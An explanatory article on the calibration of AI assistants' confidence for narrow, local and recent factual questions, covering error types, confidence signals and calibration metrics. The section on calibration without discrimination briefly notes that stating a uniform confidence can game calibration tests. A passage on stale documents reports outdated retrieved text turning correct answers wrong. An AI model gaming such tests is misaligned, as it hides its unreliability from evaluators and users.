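# Calibration of AI assistants on narrow, local and recent factual questions

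## Narrow, local and recent questions, and the ways an answer can be wrong

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is well calibrated if the confidence it conveys matches how often it is right. Similarly, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration is of particular interest for questions about facts that few people write down, such as the details of a specialist field or the affairs of a small place, and about events of the last few months. How an assistant arrives at an answer to such questions depends on how it stores facts.

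### How a language model comes by its facts

Assistants run on large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. A model that reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has in effect stored the capital of France. It stores such facts in the same parameters that carry its grammar, rather than as separate entries. Researchers call knowledge stored this way parametric knowledge. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual test of it as whether a model can retrieve a fact from its parameters without an external knowledge base.

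Unlike a database lookup, a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in training and how the question is worded. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the pretraining text and tracked the probability that the model gave them. Knowledge built up through many small updates, which gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reviews findings that the same model answers paraphrases of a question inconsistently, and that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer that B is A. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the fact left no trace in the parameters.

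Post-training, the second stage, turns this text predictor into an assistant that responds to questions and instructions. Developers train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. This stage seems to add little factual knowledge. According to research surveyed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), teaching a model new facts this way is slow and can lead it to make false statements, and the training may mainly teach the model to extract what it already stored during pretraining. Post-training has more influence on how the model answers, including whether it hedges, declines or answers without qualification.

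### Training cutoffs and web search

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers often publish a cutoff, but the published date is only a rough guide. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on monthly sets of multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American financial facts, and looked for the month in which each model's accuracy settled at a lower level. That month matched the published cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026). For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, two months later than OpenAI's stated date of April 30. A model's knowledge can also become less complete long before its cutoff. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall on questions about October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff.

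Some models' knowledge drops off at more than one date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and found two drops in Claude Sonnet 4's performance, in February 2023 and December 2024, although Anthropic declared a single cutoff of January 2025. Asking a model for its cutoff can also be unreliable. Grok-4 gave its own as November 2023, a year earlier than the date that xAI declared and the test supported. A model's release date is a firm upper limit on its knowledge, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, unless the developer later adds news to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

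Researchers call it closed-book answering when an assistant answers from its parameters alone. With web search, the assistant sends queries to a search engine, software copies text from the results into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that text and its parametric knowledge. Search can supply facts from after the cutoff, but it works only if a suitable, up-to-date page exists, the search engine finds it, and the model reads it correctly. The assistant also has to run a search in the first place, and Pęzik and colleagues note that models with search access may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date.

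### Narrow, local and recent

A question is *narrow* if few sources record its answer. It is *local* if its answer concerns a small place, such as a town or a county. It is *recent* if its answer is new or has changed since the model's training. Recency therefore depends on the model. An appointment made in 2025 is recent for a model with a 2024 cutoff, but not for one with a 2026 cutoff.

The properties often occur together, but each can occur alone. The title of a little-cited dissertation from 2001 is narrow without being local or recent. Lake Placid, a village in New York State, hosted the 1980 Winter Olympics, a local fact that thousands of sources record. The killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, the subject of one question in *LLMLagBench*, was recent for any model with an earlier cutoff. It was not narrow, since the stories behind that test appeared in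 ten news outlets on average.

This invented example is narrow, local and recent. Suppose Joan Petrie was the clerk of Harlow County, a farming county of 6,000 people, from 2010 until January 2026, when Carl Dunning took over. The clerk keeps the county's records and runs its elections. A user asks an assistant with a training cutoff in late 2025 who the county clerk is.

The question is narrow because the clerk's name appears on the county website, in a state directory, in the legal notices of a weekly newspaper and hardly anywhere else. The name may have appeared too rarely in the pretraining data for the model to learn it, a mechanism that the section on rare facts discusses.

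Local questions can also make it harder to identify the right place or office. Another state may have its own Harlow County, and the same job may be called "recorder" or "auditor" in a neighboring state. The documents are also hard to reach. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) built *LocalBench*, a test of 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, and many of the questions come from local news and local Reddit forums. They note that search engines rarely index such sources comprehensively, that formats vary, and that a reader often has to piece the answer together from several places.

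Assistants get recent facts wrong because their training text is out of date, which is a separate problem from scarcity. Sixteen years of text name Petrie as clerk, and text from before the cutoff cannot show Dunning in the post. Adding more old documents about Harlow County would reduce the scarcity but make the outdated name more likely. If the county had instead created the office in 2026, there would be no former clerk to name, and a wrong answer would have to come from somewhere else.

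### Four outcomes

An assistant can answer a factual question correctly, partly correctly or wrongly, or it can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. "Carl Dunning" is correct. "Carl Dunning, clerk since 2024" is partly correct, because the date is wrong. "Joan Petrie" is wrong. "Probably Joan Petrie, though this may have changed" is also wrong, but the assistant has tried to express low confidence, so a calibration test has to treat this answer differently from a flat assertion.

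The line between these outcomes depends on the marking rule, which varies between tests. Gao and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 2% of the true figure. In a test of companies' past earnings per share, Li and colleagues accept an error of five cents or 10%, whichever is larger. Pęzik and colleagues mark on a scale from 0 to 2, giving 1 to an answer that captures part of the reference answer, whereas many other tests mark answers only as right or wrong.

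Evaluations should report abstention separately from accuracy, because models with the same accuracy can abstain at very different rates. On the numerical questions in *LocalBench*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had an accuracy of 6.2%, but GPT-4o gave a substantive answer to 39.8% of the questions and GPT-4.1 to all of them.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

People often call any false answer from an assistant a hallucination, and some studies count invented and outdated details together. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of a study by public-service media, reports major accuracy issues in 20% of more than 3,000 answers about the news. That figure combines hallucinated details with outdated information, so readers can't tell how common each is. The two kinds of error have different causes and remedies, and so do two other kinds.

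A *fabrication* is a specific detail with no basis in any source. If the assistant names a "Margaret Toll" as clerk, and no such person has had anything to do with the office or a similar one, the name is a fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama models each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. *HAD* (2025), which classifies such errors, distinguishes invented claims about a real person, like these, from the invention of a person or thing that does not exist.

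A *stale answer*, like "Joan Petrie", was once true but no longer is. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to find such answers in six small models with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's cutoff in September 2022; Josh Shapiro had since succeeded him. Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff. Wolf was the best answer the training text could support, but the model named Tuchel even though the text could have included newer information.

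The share of wrong answers that are out of date varies a lot by model. Elbadry and colleagues sorted wrong answers about facts that had changed since the cutoff, and former holders of the post made up 14% of them for Qwen 2.5 and 48% for the larger Gemma 2 model. Both models have at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading assistants, so the shares may not apply to those assistants. But they show that a wrong name isn't necessarily invented.

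Assistants can still give stale answers when they search the web, because the page they find may be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical questions it had already answered correctly without any document, this time adding one outdated document to each. The model's answer became wrong in 74 of 83 cases.

In a *confusion with a similar entity*, the assistant gives a detail that is true of something else, such as the clerk of the other Harlow County or Harlow County's treasurer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with pairs of similar scientists. They wrote a short biography that fitted both, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist the text described. In the version that supplied only the names, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and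 DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. Many of these errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

A *misread source* is an error in which the assistant takes the wrong answer from a document that contains the right one. For example, an assistant asked for the clerk's name finds the newspaper's report that a judge swore in Carl Dunning as clerk, and gives the judge's name. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a study of reading under deliberately distracting conditions, 29.9% of errors were choices of the wrong item of the right type from a passage, such as "2017" instead of "2019". This kind of error cannot occur in closed-book answering, where there is no document to misread. It also differs from the error with the medical documents,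 where the source itself was out of date.

These kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Fabrication is the hardest to establish, because the examiner must show that no source supports the detail. Elbadry and colleagues classify an answer as "confabulation" when it names nobody recorded as having held the post in question, but they caution that the record may be incomplete. One of their examples is the answer "Bilić" to a question about the coach of NK Lokomotiva, a club in Zagreb. Slaven Bilić is a Croatian coach who once managed Lokomotiv Moscow, so the answer may well come from confusing the two clubs. The problem is worse for narrow facts, since the only source that would explain a strange answer may be a page the examiner never finds.

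### What calibration asks for

An assistant is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, about 30% of those it gives with 30% confidence are correct, and so on. A calibrated assistant can still be wrong. If it wrongly names Joan Petrie with 30% confidence, but three in ten of its answers at that level are right, it has still given the user a sound reason to telephone the courthouse. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single answer cannot prove or disprove it. It also applies to every kind of error. An assistant whose confidence is low when it invents names but high when it gives outdated ones will mislead people about anything that changes.

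Answers to narrow, local and recent questions are often hard to check for the same reasons they are hard to get right: the sources are few, hard to find or out of date. The reader may then have only the assistant's apparent certainty to go by. Readers have little need of that certainty when they can check the answer themselves. Someone in Harlow County can look at the notice on the courthouse door, and the name of a national leader takes seconds to confirm.

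Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on outdated American standards with higher thresholds. It did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, and it gave no indication that its information might be out of date.

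## What counts as an assistant's confidence

An assistant's confidence can be measured in several ways, unlike a weather forecaster's, which is published as a single number. Researchers can read the probabilities a model computes for its own words, ask it for a percentage, repeat the question and count matching answers, interpret hedges such as "probably", or treat the fact that it answered as a sign of confidence. These measures can differ widely for the same answer, so a finding that a model is overconfident means little unless readers know which one the researchers used.

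### Token probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are easy to turn into a confidence when the question is multiple-choice. The researcher tells the model to reply with a single letter, reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D, scales them to add up to one, and takes the highest as the confidence.

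Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers because they usually span several tokens. Suppose a name takes three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives 0.65. But the product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers score close to zero whether they are right or wrong. Averaging avoids that problem and gives 0.87. Neither figure separates uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are the same answer.

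*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these signals in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Token probability was the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a smaller check with free-text answers, it did worse than hedging words, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.54, against 0.49 for hedges. Both results are poor, since a perfect score is 0.

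Post-training can also make token probabilities less informative. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this, with 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The models came from five developers and were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The paper compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions that also had instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Many of the tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question.

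Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. A researcher can correct an overconfident model's scores by scaling them down, as long as they are still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Scaling can do little when nearly every score is close to 1. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and had polarized probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and had more spread-out probabilities. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the developers have not disclosed enough to test that.

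One variant, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence. It has the same weakness. In the benchmark, many models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, either with its answer or afterwards. This works with any assistant, even if its developer hides token probabilities. But the percentage is itself generated text, and a model can produce "90%" because that figure is common in writing.

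Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models repeatedly stated the same few high confidence figures, which were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. The models tested by Terranova and colleagues tended to give multiples of five, and stated confidence was the worst calibrated of the signals compared. Stated confidence could also be too low. Some models gave figures below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

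More recent models have done better on easier questions. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 short trivia questions (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*). They measured how well the stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek scored 0.956 and Sonnet 0.937.

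These are high scores from a small sample. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, so a few different answers could have changed the result noticeably. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct answers. One official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when he won eight. Marking mistakes like this make a model that answered correctly look overconfident.

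The percentage also depends on how the question about confidence is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it in equivalent ways, for example by asking for the probability that it was wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% line, so someone who checked only answers below 80% would have checked a different set depending on the wording.

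### Sampling agreement

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers measure sampling agreement by asking the question several times in separate conversations and counting how many answers match. If seven out of ten answers name the same person, the agreement is 70%.

The answers must match in meaning, and comparing their text is not enough. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to handle this:

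1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other, and put those that do in the same group.
3. Work out the share *p* of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, it is 0.90, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. These values come from counting answers; another version weights them by token probability. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

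In the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, agreement was the only well-calibrated signal for long answers. Meyer and colleagues found almost the reverse, with agreement scoring an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, well below stated confidence. Differences in the models, questions and number of samples could explain this. Müller and colleagues used long scientific problems and ten samples, while Meyer and colleagues used short trivia questions and three samples, which allow only four possible scores. The trivia test produced so few errors that it is too early to say stated confidence is now a better signal than agreement in current assistants.

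### Why agreement is not knowledge

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be false. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors in the trivia test, and two of Sonnet's eight, recurred in all three extra samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and warn that it misses errors a model has learned consistently from its training data. Stale answers, such as the name of a former county clerk, are probably learned errors.

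A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models reliably answered correctly. They then put the questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for certainty that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The study deliberately excluded cases where a model gives a false answer however the question is worded, so it does not show how common those are.

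The opposite problem arises when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of the model's 20 answers, 12 are ibuprofen, 6 are acetaminophen and 2 are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but acetaminophen gets an agreement score of only 30%.

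To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B increased from 48% to 62%, while its average agreement fell from 51% to 36%. Agreement fell nearly three times as much as it did for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers. Local questions often have several correct answers. "Name a restaurant in Harlow" may have a dozen, so low agreement on it would not be a sign of ignorance.

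Mistakes in grouping answers can also lower the measured agreement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the model's answer as unreliable, although the dates did not conflict.

### Hedging words

Assistants can also express confidence through phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely that". Researchers have to convert these phrases into numbers, usually by asking people or another model how likely a claim sounds. They can then compare that number with accuracy, as in ordinary calibration, or with another signal from the same model.

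Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) made the second comparison in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They sampled 20 extra answers to each question and called a hedge faithful if the certainty it conveyed matched the share of samples consistent with the original answer. The score for an answer is 1 minus the difference between the two. If an answer sounds 95% certain but only 40% of the samples are consistent with it, the score is 0.45. They gave each level of agreement equal weight when averaging the scores, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

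GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when simply asked a question, because they did not hedge at all. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped somewhat, and Gemini Ultra got the best score, 0.70, on questions about mostly obscure subjects. But the models often hedged on answers they gave consistently and did not hedge on answers that varied.

Later work has confirmed the problem in more models and found partial remedies. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Prompting them to reflect on their own certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise found that most models hedge unreliably but that careful prompting helps. *Teaching Language Models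 to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trained models further to add hedges that reflect how consistent their answers are.

These tests may underrate a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, since a reader could learn its usage. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they calculated the average agreement of the sentences in which a model used it, then checked how well that average predicted agreement elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on a different set. The phrases also had similar averages, so choosing "possibly" over "probably" conveyed little. Much of the apparent order among phrases came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences,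 so a reader may learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

Researchers disagree about what hedges should track. Most calibration methods aim to match hedges to accuracy, whereas Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for faithfulness, which means matching them to how consistent the model's answers are. They reason that a model cannot always detect that it is wrong, but it already contains information about its consistency. Users could at least tell from a faithful hedge whether they would probably get the same answer again. The two aims can conflict. When Liu and colleagues applied two established methods for matching confidence to accuracy, faithfulness scores fell from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.3.

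Yona and colleagues accept that faithful hedging leaves some confident errors in place, which they call "honest mistakes". This is a serious limitation for recent facts. A model that names the former clerk every time is being faithful when it names her without a hedge, but it still misleads the user.

### The decision to answer

When an assistant answers a question it could have declined, it implies some confidence in the answer. Researchers record this by sorting responses into attempts and abstentions. This measure is crude because it doesn't distinguish an answer that barely clears the model's threshold for answering from one that clears it easily.

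The threshold for answering also varies with the model and the instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had different abstention rates on *LocalBench*. In the 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues, models declined about 1% of questions under a standard prompt and 10% when asked to express uncertainty. The decision to answer can also contradict another signal. DeepSeek-V3 implied that it knew Adam Kalai's birthday when it answered the question, but it gave three different dates, which implied that it didn't.

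### Five signals on one question

Suppose a user asks in March 2026 who the clerk of Harlow County is, and the assistant, working without web search, gives the stale answer "I believe it's Joan Petrie." A researcher then measures the assistant's confidence in each of the five ways, with these invented results:

| Signal | Observation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model divides its probability among "Joan Petrie", "Joan M. Petrie" and "The clerk is Joan Petrie" | 58% for the exact words "Joan Petrie" |
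| Stated confidence | Asked for a percentage, the assistant gives 85% | 85% |
| Sampling agreement | Ten answers out of ten name Petrie | 100% |
| Hedging words | "I believe" | 50% to 75%, depending on the reader |
| Decision to answer | The assistant gives a name | High enough to answer |

A calibration test based on agreement would count this wrong answer as an error made with complete confidence, while one based on token probability would group the same answer with those expected to be wrong about four times in ten.

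### What readers infer

People cannot see most of these measurements, so researchers have also studied what people infer from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments run at the University of California, Irvine, with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

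People who read the models' normal explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token-based confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' reliability. The overestimate may differ in size in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

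The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers that began "I am not sure" least, those with "I am somewhat sure" more, and those with "I am sure" most. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. Exact details may have a similar effect, a possibility covered in a later section.

The university's summary, UC Irvine (2025), describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence, but participants in the experiment saw all three wordings at all levels of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues afterwards selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and in those cases people's estimates were closer to the truth. This suggests that matched wording would help, but the selection only simulates it. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also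 chose an answer, their choices did not become more accurate.

Matched wording would still mean different things to different people. Terranova and colleagues asked speakers of seven languages what range of confidence hedged answers conveyed. English speakers gave ranges about 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers read less confidence into expressions of high certainty than speakers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful expressions.

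### Which signal the user sees

An ordinary user sees whether the assistant answered, how long and detailed the answer is, and whether it hedges. Users can also ask for a percentage. They can repeat the question in new conversations to see roughly how well the answers agree, but few are likely to. Chat apps do not normally show token probabilities. Users are therefore least likely to have the signals that did best in several of these studies.

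A model can be calibrated on one confidence signal and not on another because the signals come from different processes, and training does not force them to match. Token probabilities and agreement reflect how the model distributes its probability among possible answers. A stated percentage or a hedge is text the model generates, and the examples and ratings used in post-training shape it. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally worsened calibration for token probability and agreement but improved it for stated percentages and hedges.

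The measured confidence of Llama 3.1 70B depended heavily on the method. On the MACE questions with a single correct answer, it was right 48% of the time. Its agreement averaged 51%, close to its accuracy, though matching averages do not prove that it was calibrated at every level. When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, it gave an average of 95%.

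## Calibration and how it is computed

To compute an assistant's calibration, a researcher needs to know how confident the assistant was in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the answer was right. Several measures combine the two, and an assistant can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the signed gap

Researchers usually first sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, they calculate the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*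 (2026) explains.

In one version of the test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence on them was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%, so on a reliability diagram the point for that bin lies 15.6 percentage points below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number:

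ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

The sum runs over the bins. For each bin, *n* is the number of answers, *a* the accuracy and *c* the average confidence. *N* is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Because ECE ignores the direction of each error, researchers also report the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy over all the answers. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

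The following invented results for 100 answers show the difference:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 75% | −20 points |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | +15 points |
| 50 | 95% | 80% | +15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.16. The signed gap is only +8 points (81% confidence and 73% accuracy), because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so ECE depends partly on where the researcher draws the boundaries. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids this dependence by using a smoothed ECE without bins.

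### The Brier score

The Brier score works on individual answers and needs no bins:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* − *z*)²

Here *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that gave 50% confidence every time would score 0.25 however often it was right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than if it had always given 50%.

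A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right, but the score measures more than calibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) splits it into two parts. One is calibration error, the squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. The other is the uncertainty that remains at each level, *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy at that level. This uncertainty is highest when half the answers are right. One model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another and still be less well calibrated.

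### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A model that gets 80% of a test right and states 80% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. *The ACUTE Protocol* describes this as a way of gaming calibration tests. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The trivia test of DeepSeek and Sonnet used AUROC, which measures discrimination, or how often a model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half, so a model that always states 80% confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance.

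A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and states 60% confidence on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.42 because its 60% answers are always right and its 50% answers are always wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

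Real models differ in this way too. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports almost identical ECEs for GPT-4o (0.234) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.235). Their AUROCs were 0.522 and 0.812, so Gemini's confidence would help someone choose which answers to check, while GPT-4o's would give almost no help. GPT-4o's Brier score was also 0.234. ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate when a model always states 100% confidence, so GPT-4o was probably close to doing that.

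When an assistant discriminates weakly between its right and wrong answers, withholding doubtful answers also removes many right ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5%, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. They estimate that this loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. DeepSeek Flash later scored slightly above that level, but only in the small trivia test.

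### When errors in two groups cancel

Pooled results can hide poor calibration on a particular kind of question. Suppose a model answers 800 questions about common facts and 200 about local ones, with a stated confidence of 80% in each answer. If it gets 90% of the common questions and 40% of the local ones right, its overall accuracy is 80%, so it appears well calibrated even though it is underconfident on the common questions and overconfident on the local ones.

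| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 720 | 90% | 80% | −10 points | 0.10 |
| Local | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% | +40 points | 0.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

The Brier scores follow from the 0.04 for each right answer and 0.64 for each wrong one:

- Common: 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10
- Local: 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40
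- All: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

The pooled signed gap and the pooled ECE are both zero, yet the model gets 60% of local questions wrong while stating 80% confidence. The pooled Brier score doesn't reveal this error either, because it would still be 0.16 if the model got 80% right in both groups.

If the model instead stated 90% on common questions and 40% on local ones, the pooled ECE would still be zero. The Brier score would improve to 0.12, and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Researchers therefore have to check calibration separately for each group of questions that matters to users.

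Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this problem in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They asked it for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. Overall, the points lay close to the diagonal. But calibration was worse for less well-known people, and it was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. Chen and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the error that results when a model gives the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right.

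### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is the formal version of checking calibration group by group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a question that is both local and recent counts in both. Calibration in every possible group would require perfect predictions, so the definition covers only groups that can be identified from the available data.

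Detommaso and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They measure a group's error by squaring the difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level and averaging over the group's answers. A model passes if every group's error is below α / *p*, where α is a tolerance the researcher chooses and *p* is the group's share of all answers.

With α set at 0.01, the common questions in the example pass because their error of 0.01 is below their limit of 0.0125. The local questions fail, with an error of 0.16 against a limit of 0.05. The limit is looser for smaller groups. If local questions made up only 2% of the test, their limit would be 0.5, and the same 40-point gap would pass. A researcher who cares about a rare kind of question therefore needs a strict tolerance or a test with many such questions.

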